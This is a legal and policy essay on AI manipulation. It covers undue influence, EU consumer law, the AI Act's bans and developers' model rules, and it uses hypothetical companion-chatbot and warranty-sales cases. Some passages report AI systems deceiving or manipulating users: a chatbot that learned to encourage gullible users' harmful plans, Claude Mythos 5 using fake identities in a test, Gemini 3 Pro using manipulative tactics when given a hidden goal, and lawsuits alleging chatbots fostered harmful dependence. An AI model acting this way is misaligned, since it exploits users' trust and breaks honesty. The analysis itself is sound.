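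Undue influence is hard to prove because it usually happens in private, so the courts allow it to be inferred. The person complaining must normally show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that the influence was proper. A gift calls for an explanation if it is too large to be accounted for by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without this condition, the law would absurdly treat every child's birthday present to a parent as suspect.

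The law assumes that one party has influence over the other in some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, but not in marriage. A wife's guarantee of her husband's debts also does not ordinarily call for explanation, because she usually has an interest in the success of a business that supports the family.

Under the law of undue influence, courts can intervene even when the recipient of a gift has done nothing wrong. In the Court of Appeal case *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a retired teacher who lived alone gave £297,005, nearly 92% of his savings and investments, to a neighbour who had been caring for him. This left him with about £27,000 in the bank and a likely tax bill of almost £50,000, though he also had a house and a pension. The court said that judges intervene in such cases as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of trust. The neighbour therefore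 had to show that he had made the gift after "full, free and informed thought", which was difficult because she had never told him the total.

### Could a companion chatbot exert undue influence?

Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot for eight months and comes to rely on its advice about his bills and savings. He then spends £30,000 of his £33,000 savings on virtual presents for the chatbot, which he buys from its operator. He later wants the money back.

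He would first have to identify who influenced him. *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) notes that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI companions pursue purposes defined by humans. In this case the operator set the purpose and received the money, so it is the obvious party to sue. The chatbot may have no intentions, but that would not necessarily defeat his claim. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts routinely infer intent from conduct or attribute it to someone, and have never treated it simply as a description of a mental state.

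It is less certain whether trust in software is enough. Lord Nicholls's approach helps the man because it depends on how much trust someone placed in the other party rather than on the type of relationship. It also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists and companions encourage the kind of trust that fiduciary duties depend on. Someone who owes these duties, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first.

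The operator could reply that the man was an ordinary customer who knew he was buying a product. The House of Lords accepted that a bank does not normally have this kind of influence over its customers, even though many rely on their bank. The best evidence would probably be the man's conversations with the chatbot. If he regularly asked it what to do with his savings and followed its advice, that looks like trust in the relevant sense. His claim is weaker if he only enjoyed flirting with it.

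Spending nine tenths of his savings on virtual presents would surely call for explanation, while a £10 subscription would not. The operator could try to show that he had thought about the spending and believed the presents were worth it. Evidence that he had received independent advice would help the operator's case, though Lord Nicholls warned that people can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence.

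If a court treated the operator as the influencing party, the man would not have to prove that the operator knew he was vulnerable. Knowledge matters more when the transaction is with a third party. If he had also borrowed against his house to pay for the presents, he would have to show at least that the bank ought to have known about the influence to escape the loan. *Etridge* requires banks to take precautions whenever someone guarantees a partner's debts, because the guarantor usually gains nothing directly and the risk of abuse is high. The bank would not have that warning if the man borrowed for himself.

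The precautions in *Etridge* could be a useful model for operators. A bank has to make sure that a wife understands the risk, usually by having a solicitor explain it. It does not have to question her about her marriage, which would be intrusive and often useless. A companion app could similarly block unusually large purchases until the user has waited a few days and talked to a person who earns nothing from the sale.

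### Why wills are harder to challenge

The man's family would find the gift harder to challenge if he left the £30,000 to the operator in his will, because English law does not presume undue influence in wills. According to Blake Morgan's *Modernising wills law*, a challenger must prove coercion that overpowered the person's wishes and led to a will they would not otherwise have made. Months of affectionate conversation would probably not be enough, even if they could have been grounds for setting aside a gift made during his lifetime.

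In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that this standard fails to protect vulnerable people, partly because the evidence is often hidden. In *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom*, it proposes letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The government was still considering the proposals on 30 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026). Hidden evidence is an easier problem to solve with a chatbot because the operator may have a record of every conversation, though the family would still need to obtain it.

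### The EU directive on unfair trading

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's existing law on unfair trading. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that it prohibits misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices if they cause the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Practices on the directive's blacklist are unlawful without proof of that effect. A practice can breach the directive without involving a threat or a relationship of trust.

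A misleading action can consist entirely of accurate statements if their presentation deceives people. A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. English courts can find undue influence without any pressure, but the directive requires it.

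In EU law, the average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered how far this hypothetical consumer shares real people's biases. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, which could make borrowers think they had to take both. The Italian consumer authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts, and it found the practice aggressive when the lender did not comply.

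The court accepted that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer. But *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), an analysis of the judgment, says a bias makes a practice unfair only if there is proof that it would materially distort a reasonable person's behaviour in the particular situation, which it calls a high bar. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the judgment as a cautious update. The court also held that presenting the products together was not aggressive in itself, because it involved no pressure, but left the Italian courts to decide whether it was misleading. If they found it unfair, the authority could order a cooling-off period unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

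Selling a warranty with a laptop is much like selling insurance with a loan, so the judgment helps with the warranty case. The version with the invented midnight deadline is the easiest to judge because that tactic is on the blacklist.

When the assistant leaves out the 5% failure rate, the shop cannot simply answer that a well-informed buyer would have known it. In *Compass Banca*, the court said that being reasonably well-informed means having general knowledge, not knowledge of facts specific to the transaction. A regulator would still have to show that the figure was important enough to require disclosure. The shop could argue that insurance sellers do not usually publish how often customers claim. The regulator's best reply is that the warranty costs 120 euros and saves buyers an average of 15, which most of them would probably want to know.

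The undisclosed commission is a weaker case, since consumers can be expected to know that shops profit from what they sell. But if the assistant presents itself as a neutral adviser, the buyer has reason to set that knowledge aside, and the omission becomes much more misleading.

Repeated requests after a refusal could amount to harassment. They are less likely to be undue influence, because the shop has little power over a buyer who can close the chat. The blacklist also includes persistent and unwanted sales approaches by telephone, email or other remote media, but it is debatable whether that covers a chat the buyer started.

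A shop's own sales experiments would be useful evidence in these cases. If 10% of buyers took the warranty when they saw the failure rate and 30% took it when the rate was left out, the shop could hardly say that the omission made no difference. But these figures would not decide the case by themselves, because the average-consumer test is not statistical and judges have to use their own judgement. For the same reason, a regulator can win without such figures.

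### How does American law compare?

Under the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves, but the states have similar laws.

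The ban on deception would easily cover the midnight deadline and might cover the missing 5%. Pestering is harder to cover, because it need not mislead anyone and a buyer can avoid it by leaving. An unfairness claim would be stronger against a companion chatbot that made leaving painful, especially if the operator knew many users found it hard to stop using it.

Suppose a companion app shows the message "I'll miss you" whenever someone tries to cancel, and a million users each pay 10 euros for one more month. Duress does not apply because there is no threat. A claim of undue influence is unlikely to succeed because a 10-euro payment doesn't call for a special explanation, however much the user trusts the chatbot. Under consumer law, courts and regulators can consider the practice as a whole, including the 10 million euros it brought in, and decide whether the message misled users or improperly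 affected their choice.

All these laws are hard to apply to influence that doesn't lead to a transaction. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* considers an AI companion that gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant, and finds significant gaps in the law in this and three other scenarios. In the companion's case, there is no transaction for a court to cancel on grounds of undue influence, and no purchase for consumer law to cover unless the companion also keeps the user paying.

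### What have courts decided about chatbots?

Most of the recent American cases concern serious harm rather than sales. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the app's design was defective. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and did not decide whether the design had caused the death.

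Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so the case will not answer that question. Stan also reports that courts have rejected the use of Section 230 for chatbots. This federal law protects online services from liability for what their users post. Even without that defence available to the company, claimants still have to prove that it did something wrong. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This may make it harder for remaining claimants to collect.

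In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which raises the question of influence more directly, the parents of a teenager who took his own life allege that ChatGPT's emotionally responsive design, built to maximise engagement, encouraged a dependence that ended in his death. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes the legal scholar Clare Huntington's argument that product liability should take account of the continuing relationship between a user and an AI companion. This would bring product liability closer to the law of undue influence, which also considers how trust built up. That history matters because a single message may seem harmless to someone who has not read the earlier ones.

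Other plaintiffs make related, unproven allegations. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care as a result until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If he is right, the religious language may have led him to trust the advice for reasons unrelated to its medical quality. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

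Another case centers on what a company should have foreseen. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The man who wanted his £30,000 back would not have to prove that the company should have foreseen the harm if the operator counted as the influencing party, but he would be asking only for his money.

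State governments are now suing too. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, with many claims similar to those Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If these cases also settle, the companies may change their products without any court deciding when a chatbot's influence becomes unlawful.

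## What does the EU AI Act prohibit?

The EU's 2024 AI Act partly settles when a chatbot's influence becomes unlawful. Article 5 bans selling or using AI in the EU for certain practices, including harmful manipulation (point (a)) and the exploitation of certain vulnerable people (point (b)). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. This interpretation is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's web page for the adopted text, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

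### Four conditions for manipulation

Point (a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
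4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The condition about sale or use is easy to meet because it covers both the company that supplies a system and a business that uses it. The shop in the warranty case therefore could not leave all responsibility to the model's developer. Developers may still study manipulative techniques before release, but this exemption does not cover real-world trials.

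The European Commission says in paragraph 69 that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require such intent. A system might learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this), or because people give it better ratings when it manipulates them. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether an AI can have intentions. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to encourage the harmful plans of gullible users, and it would probably meet the "purposefully" condition if a company released it.

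The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the supplier took appropriate precautions. It treats a chatbot's accidental falsehoods similarly if the supplier has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. This gives some support to the view that careless designers are to blame for what their systems do.

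The Act's preamble also extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The assistant that keeps asking after a refusal could therefore fall under the Act if a buyer couldn't resist it. For similar reasons, telling users they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception but does not guarantee that a company complies with the ban.

The European Commission judges whether a technique distorts behaviour by its effect on the average member of the affected group, a test adapted from consumer law. When a system tailors its influence to each user, authorities may consider its effect on a particular individual instead. A system can be banned for its effects even if its supplier meant well. In one example, a wellbeing chatbot meant to keep people healthy pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if it was foreseeable that some users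 would follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and the supplier did nothing to prevent it.

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission says the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and suggests considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, whether small harms add up, and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify.

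### Age, disability and poverty

Under point (b), a regulator has to show that a system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and that this materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, point (b) omits the impairment requirement because these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

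The Commission's examples of prohibited exploitation include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, scams aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and an algorithm that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. A shop that varies its offers by the customer's phone model is not exploiting a specific economic situation, even though the model is some indication of income.

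A specific situation can be temporary. Unemployment and heavy debt may qualify, so an assistant that targeted laptop buyers because they were deep in debt could meet this condition. Point (b) probably would not protect a buyer who is merely anxious about spending 120 euros.

Paragraph 109 excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities covered by point (b), because anyone can be lonely and loneliness is not specifically social or economic in the Commission's sense. Exploiting it may still fall under point (a), but the regulator must then also prove a prohibited technique and an appreciable impairment. A lonely man of forty who spent his savings on virtual presents for a companion chatbot would have to rely on point (a), while a man of eighty who did the same might be able to rely on point (b) if the app had exploited his failing memory. This distinction is hard to defend when both men lost the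 same amount to the same app for much the same reason.

### Why the warranty case falls outside the ban

The invented midnight deadline meets most of the conditions. The shop uses an AI system, and the deadline is a deceptive technique because it is false and pushes buyers to decide quickly. If a buyer would have declined the warranty when given a day to think, the deadline probably also materially distorted her behaviour.

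It does not meet the harm requirement. She loses 105 euros on average, and never more than the 120 she paid. That is annoying, but hardly a significant financial harm for most people who can afford a laptop.

The number of buyers does not obviously change the result. If the deadline sold 100,000 unwanted warranties, buyers would lose 10.5 million euros in total. The European Commission accepts that scale matters but says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A company can therefore take a very large sum in small amounts from many people without breaching Article 5. Other laws have to cover such cases, and the existing rules on unfair trading already ban false deadlines without any threshold of harm.

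The other six versions of the warranty case fall outside the prohibition for the same reason, and some also fail an earlier condition. For example, an assistant that gives all the figures is not using a prohibited technique.

The result could be different for a more vulnerable customer. The Commission says that selling unnecessary insurance to older people can cause a significant loss of savings. An assistant might use a man's poor memory to sell him 40 appliance warranties over two years, for a total of 4,800 euros. Each sale would look like the one in the warranty case, but an authority could consider them together.

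### Two companion apps and a stop-smoking chatbot

The European Commission describes two companion apps that imitate people and respond to users' emotions. The ban could cover the first, which makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour (paragraph 88). It permits the second, which is more appealing and engaging because of its human manner but does not otherwise manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency (paragraph 134).

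The two apps differ mainly in what happens to their users. A company may not know which one it has built until people have used it for months, and the same app may be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few. If one in a thousand of an app's two million users became seriously dependent on it, that would be 2,000 people. A company that never looked for them could hardly argue that it had taken appropriate precautions.

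A stranger example is a stop-smoking chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life. The Commission says it falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Quitting may cause temporary stress and discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh them. The Commission adds that there is no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits.

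That explanation follows from the four conditions, because a system is prohibited only if it meets all four. But it fits poorly with the Commission's account of the ban's purpose, which is to protect autonomy as well as wellbeing. The chatbot's technique is hidden even if its goal is not, and the Commission does not mention users agreeing to the technique. The health assistant that exaggerated a smoker's risk of death would probably escape the ban for the same reason. Renzo would object to both, since neither leaves people free to choose the goal. The Commission requires explicit consent for medical treatment that uses subliminal techniques, and it would have been more consistent to require it for the stop-smoking chatbot too.

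### How the Commission describes lawful persuasion

In paragraphs 127 to 133 of its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is transparent. The system explains its objectives and gives people accurate information, and it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. People know that someone is trying to influence them and can choose whether to accept it. Persuasion tends to serve the interests of both sides, whereas a manipulator often benefits in ways that harm the other person. A practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection.

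In one pair of examples, a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is using persuasion, while one that secretly detects when someone is most likely to buy and then offers products at higher prices is manipulating them. The second example resembles Calo's florist, who raises the price after a customer's quarrel.

Consent can make even a covert technique acceptable. The Commission gives the example of people who sign up for a language course that uses subliminal techniques. They can't notice each stimulus, but they know the course contains such stimuli and chose it for that reason. This resembles Bok's idea that people can consent in advance to a general type of secrecy.

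Shared interests are a less reliable sign. A campaigner can persuade a voter honestly even though the two may want opposite things. The friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner shares her interest entirely. Most advertising would also not meet the Commission's description of persuasion, since few advertisements explain how they work. But failing to qualify as persuasion does not make a practice illegal. The Act's preamble says that advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and a practice must still meet all four conditions to be prohibited.

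### Does subliminal influence work?

The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's article series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. This was a considerable improvement, because subliminal influence in the ordinary sense, through images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, seems to have little effect.

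Subliminal messaging owes a lot of its reputation to James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published proper data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to be meaningful. Researchers now generally regard the experiment as a fabrication, but people continued to fear the technique after it was discredited. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that EU media law bans subliminal advertising, and that the Commission's guidelines connect this older ban to the AI Act.

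In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercially sold tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve memory or self-esteem. Volunteers who wanted one of these improvements listened for about a month. Some of the tapes were mislabeled, so a person who expected a memory tape might hear a self-esteem tape. Neither kind produced its promised effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

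There is better evidence for small effects under the right conditions. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus repeatedly flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, for 23 thousandths of a second while people did a computer task. Others saw a meaningless string of letters. The brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice over mineral water, but only if they were thirsty. In a 2011 follow-up, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues found that this worked on thirsty people who did not habitually drink the brand. The flashes seem to have influenced which drink thirsty people chose without making them thirsty.

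Reviews have reached similar conclusions. Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis of subliminal advertising found a negligible effect on what consumers choose. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) pooled 133 studies of words shown incidentally, some of them subliminally, and found a small average effect on behaviour, which was stronger when the words concerned something people valued. Several well-known experiments of this general kind have failed to replicate, so even this small effect may be an overestimate. Choosing iced tea over water is also far less serious than significant harm, and none of these studies shows that flashing a word can make someone give up their savings.

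### Stretching the word "subliminal"

The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people fail to notice another. This matters for chatbots that only write text, because they cannot flash a hidden word between two sentences, and the ban on subliminal techniques would hardly affect them if "subliminal" had only its ordinary meaning. An assistant that quotes the warranty at 33 cents a day, and so keeps the buyer from thinking about the missing failure rate, could be using a subliminal technique by misdirection, even though she reads every word.

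The wording comes close to a definition that Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), while the Act was still a draft. They wanted a definition that covered the manipulation people worried about, was scientifically defensible, and did not burden companies too much. They call a technique subliminal if it aims to influence people in ways they are likely to remain unaware of. People may be unaware of the attempt itself, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs.

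This definition emphasizes what people know about the influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. But a technique can count as subliminal if people are unaware of any one of these things, so the definition might cover an ordinary price tag. Most shoppers know that a shop wants them to buy, but few could explain why a price of 19.99 sells better than 20.

The broad definition of "subliminal" causes few problems in the Act because the conditions on distortion and harm already exclude the price tag. It may also have become unnecessary once Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, since regulators could then deal with misdirection under those terms and leave "subliminal" with its usual meaning.

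### Is the ban too narrow?

Critics find Article 5 both too narrow and too vague. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes the scope of its prohibitions as limited. heise online's *AI Act in practice* criticizes undefined terms for leaving companies and authorities a great deal of room for interpretation. What point (a) prohibits depends partly on the words "significant", "appreciably" and "purposefully", none of which the Act defines.

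The most serious limit is the threshold of harm. It makes sense for a ban on dangerous products, but it means that someone can deceive a person, overcome her judgement and profit from it without breaking this law, as long as the harm to her is not significant. The EU can write bans without such a threshold, and has since added two to Article 5 that do not require proof of significant harm. Jarovsky (2026) quotes both in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. One covers AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the other covers those that make child sexual abuse material.

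It is also hard to prove that an AI system caused harm, particularly psychological harm. Suppose 300 of a companion app's 100,000 users become severely depressed in a year, compared with 200 in a group of 100,000 similar people without the app. The app may be responsible for about 100 of the 300 cases, but nobody can tell which ones, so the chance that it caused any particular case is about one in three. Finding a similar group would be difficult, because people who download a companion app may already be lonelier than those who don't.

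The Act makes this somewhat easier than it sounds, because a plausible link is enough and an authority can act before any harm has occurred if harm is reasonably likely. In the invented example, an authority could rely on the extra 100 cases without tracing any of them. A supplier is not responsible for causes outside its system that it could not foresee, such as a bereavement it knew nothing about.

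The main argument for a narrow ban is the size of the penalty. A company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues in paragraph 57 that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because breaches carry the highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. It is also reasonable for companies to know in advance which practices could lead to such large fines. Less serious manipulation can still break consumer law.

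But 7% is a maximum, and authorities can impose much smaller fines for smaller wrongs. According to Jarovsky, small and medium-sized companies face whichever of the two limits is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of 1 million euros would risk at most 70,000 euros. The size of the fine is therefore a better reason for caution about unclear cases than for exempting clear deception that costs each victim 105 euros.

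### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. Around February 2026, a year after they first applied, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. The article also describes enforcement power as highly scattered, with several authorities responsible for different bans even within one country. The lack of announced action may mean that companies are complying, that cases take time or that authorities are not looking very hard for violations.

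The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Points (a) and (b) remain unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. It also increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The two additions are bans on sexual material.

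Those bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce them, and that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. It mentions no fine or decision under the older bans on manipulation. Anyone can also complain to a national authority about a breach of those older bans, so the first case about a companion app could begin with a user's complaint.

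## Which tests of acceptable influence can be applied in practice?

A developer has to decide in advance how its model should behave in millions of conversations that nobody will review, whereas a regulator can wait for a complaint. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules relevant to manipulation, but their approaches are quite different.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, comes closest to a definition. It tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also counts selective framing that deliberately creates a false impression as deception, so Claude shouldn't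 sell the laptop warranty by quoting 33 cents a day and leaving out the 5% failure rate.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not define manipulation, but it forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. In one example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is thinking of upgrading but mentions that money is tight. OpenAI wants the model to compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. The example closely resembles the case of the buyer who admits to money worries, but the rule covers revenue for OpenAI and other model providers. It does not cover an assistant that pushes a shop's warranties, because the agenda is the shop's.

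OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on manipulation.

### What operators may order

The two companies differ most in what they allow businesses that build products on their models to do. Anthropic lets these businesses, which it calls operators, restrict and customise Claude but not turn it against users. It lists false urgency among the tactics that operators may not tell Claude to use. Anthropic treats its constitution for Claude as the final authority, so its other instructions to Claude should be consistent with that document.

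OpenAI treats honesty towards users as a default that an operator can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, an operator wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. OpenAI approves of the bot telling a user who asks, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." In another, a customer service bot has a confidential instruction to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds, and OpenAI wants the bot to keep that instruction secret.

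Read literally, this would let a shop tell the model to invent the midnight deadline. Other rules might prevent that. OpenAI also tells its models to operate within applicable law, and invented deadlines are illegal in the EU. It adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. But the buyer is then protected only if the model recognises that the instruction is illegal or OpenAI catches the shop later.

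Anthropic and OpenAI both allow persuasive writing on request. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, and a persuasive essay requested by a user isn't a sincere assertion. OpenAI considers it a mistake for the model to decline when a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind".

On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not share its own opinions on divisive issues. OpenAI allows its model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate but forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group. For example, the model may not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities about the mayor. A harder case is when a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The model may give him neutral information on subjects he cares about and the general case for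 the other side, but it may not tailor an attack on the candidate to him. Otherwise, anyone could get such an attack by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

OpenAI's rule may restrict the less persuasive method. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added much less to a model's persuasiveness than concentrating on facts and evidence did. The rule allows a speech full of one-sided facts for a general audience, which could well change more votes than the letter to the neighbour. It is easier to defend the rule as a ban on exploiting people's insecurities than as a limit on persuasive power.

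### When does a model become too manipulative to release?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One of these levels is for harmful manipulation, but the framework sets no rules for individual conversations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the previous version's definition of the manipulation level, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

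Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, because a model that crosses this threshold may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The company then analyzes the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which will usually include safeguards such as safety training and monitoring. If the model is still far from the critical level, the company may just raise the threshold.

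For biological weapons and some other dangers, Google DeepMind also tracks a lower level of capability that could cause significant but less severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, and in March 2026 it still called the critical level for manipulation exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, which means somebody has to be using the model to do harm. A model that learns to flatter gullible users because they reward it, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, doesn't fit that description.

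The company may accept more risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify its own release, and none would have to be the first to accept less risk.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain no comparable threshold. Their rules apply however persuasive a model is, which suits the warranty case better because an assistant needs very little skill to invent a deadline.

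### Do models follow the rules?

*SpecEval* (2025), the most direct published test, audited 16 models from six developers, using language models to judge whether their answers complied with the developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's rules, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without being judgemental.

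An average over many rules can hide a serious failure on one of them. If a model followed 99 rules perfectly and always broke the rule against political manipulation, it would still score 99%. These models are also old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. Claude Mythos 5 broke Anthropic's rule against deception when it used fake identities with a software maintainer, though this happened in an unusual test with some safeguards off. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics when it had a hidden goal, even though its instructions forbade deception. A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so developers and outsiders also need ways to check whether it does.

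### Acting without a definition

Barnhill's advice is useful here: look for the feature that prompted an accusation of manipulation instead of a definition. When a buyer complains that an assistant manipulated her, the shop should first find out what bothered her. If she objected to a fifth request after four refusals, the shop can decide whether to allow repeated requests. That decision would not resolve a complaint about a hidden commission, which the shop can address by disclosing the commission.

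Sophie Gibert likewise thinks that the important moral questions about manipulation don't require a definition. A weakness of the approach, which isolates individual features of a case, is that features may be harmless separately but objectionable together. An assistant that is warm, remembers a user's divorce and sells something on commission might do nothing wrong in any single message, yet the user may end up trusting a salesperson as a friend. Anyone using this approach therefore still has to consider the features together before judging the case.

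According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks a law needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms governments ought to regulate. He applies the right to AI and deepfakes, and to "sludge", which means deliberately making something difficult, such as cancelling a subscription, so that people give up.

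Law often relies on approximate definitions, and judges have enforced rules against undue influence for centuries without defining it exactly. But an approximate definition leaves much of the judgment to whoever applies it. A court can hear both sides for a week, while a shop's AI assistant has about a second to decide whether to mention the warranty again. For a decision that quick, a few plain questions are more useful than an approximately defined right.

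Six such questions follow from the arguments and rules above. Some overlap with Tarsney's test of semi-ideal reflection, the golden rule of persuasive design and the European Commission's marks of lawful persuasion. Each question gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Disclosure and reflection

One test is whether the influence would still work if the system disclosed to the person what it was doing and why. This test works well for the health assistant that exaggerated a smoker's risk to frighten him, but poorly for pestering. An assistant could announce that it will keep asking until the buyer agrees, and she might give in even sooner.

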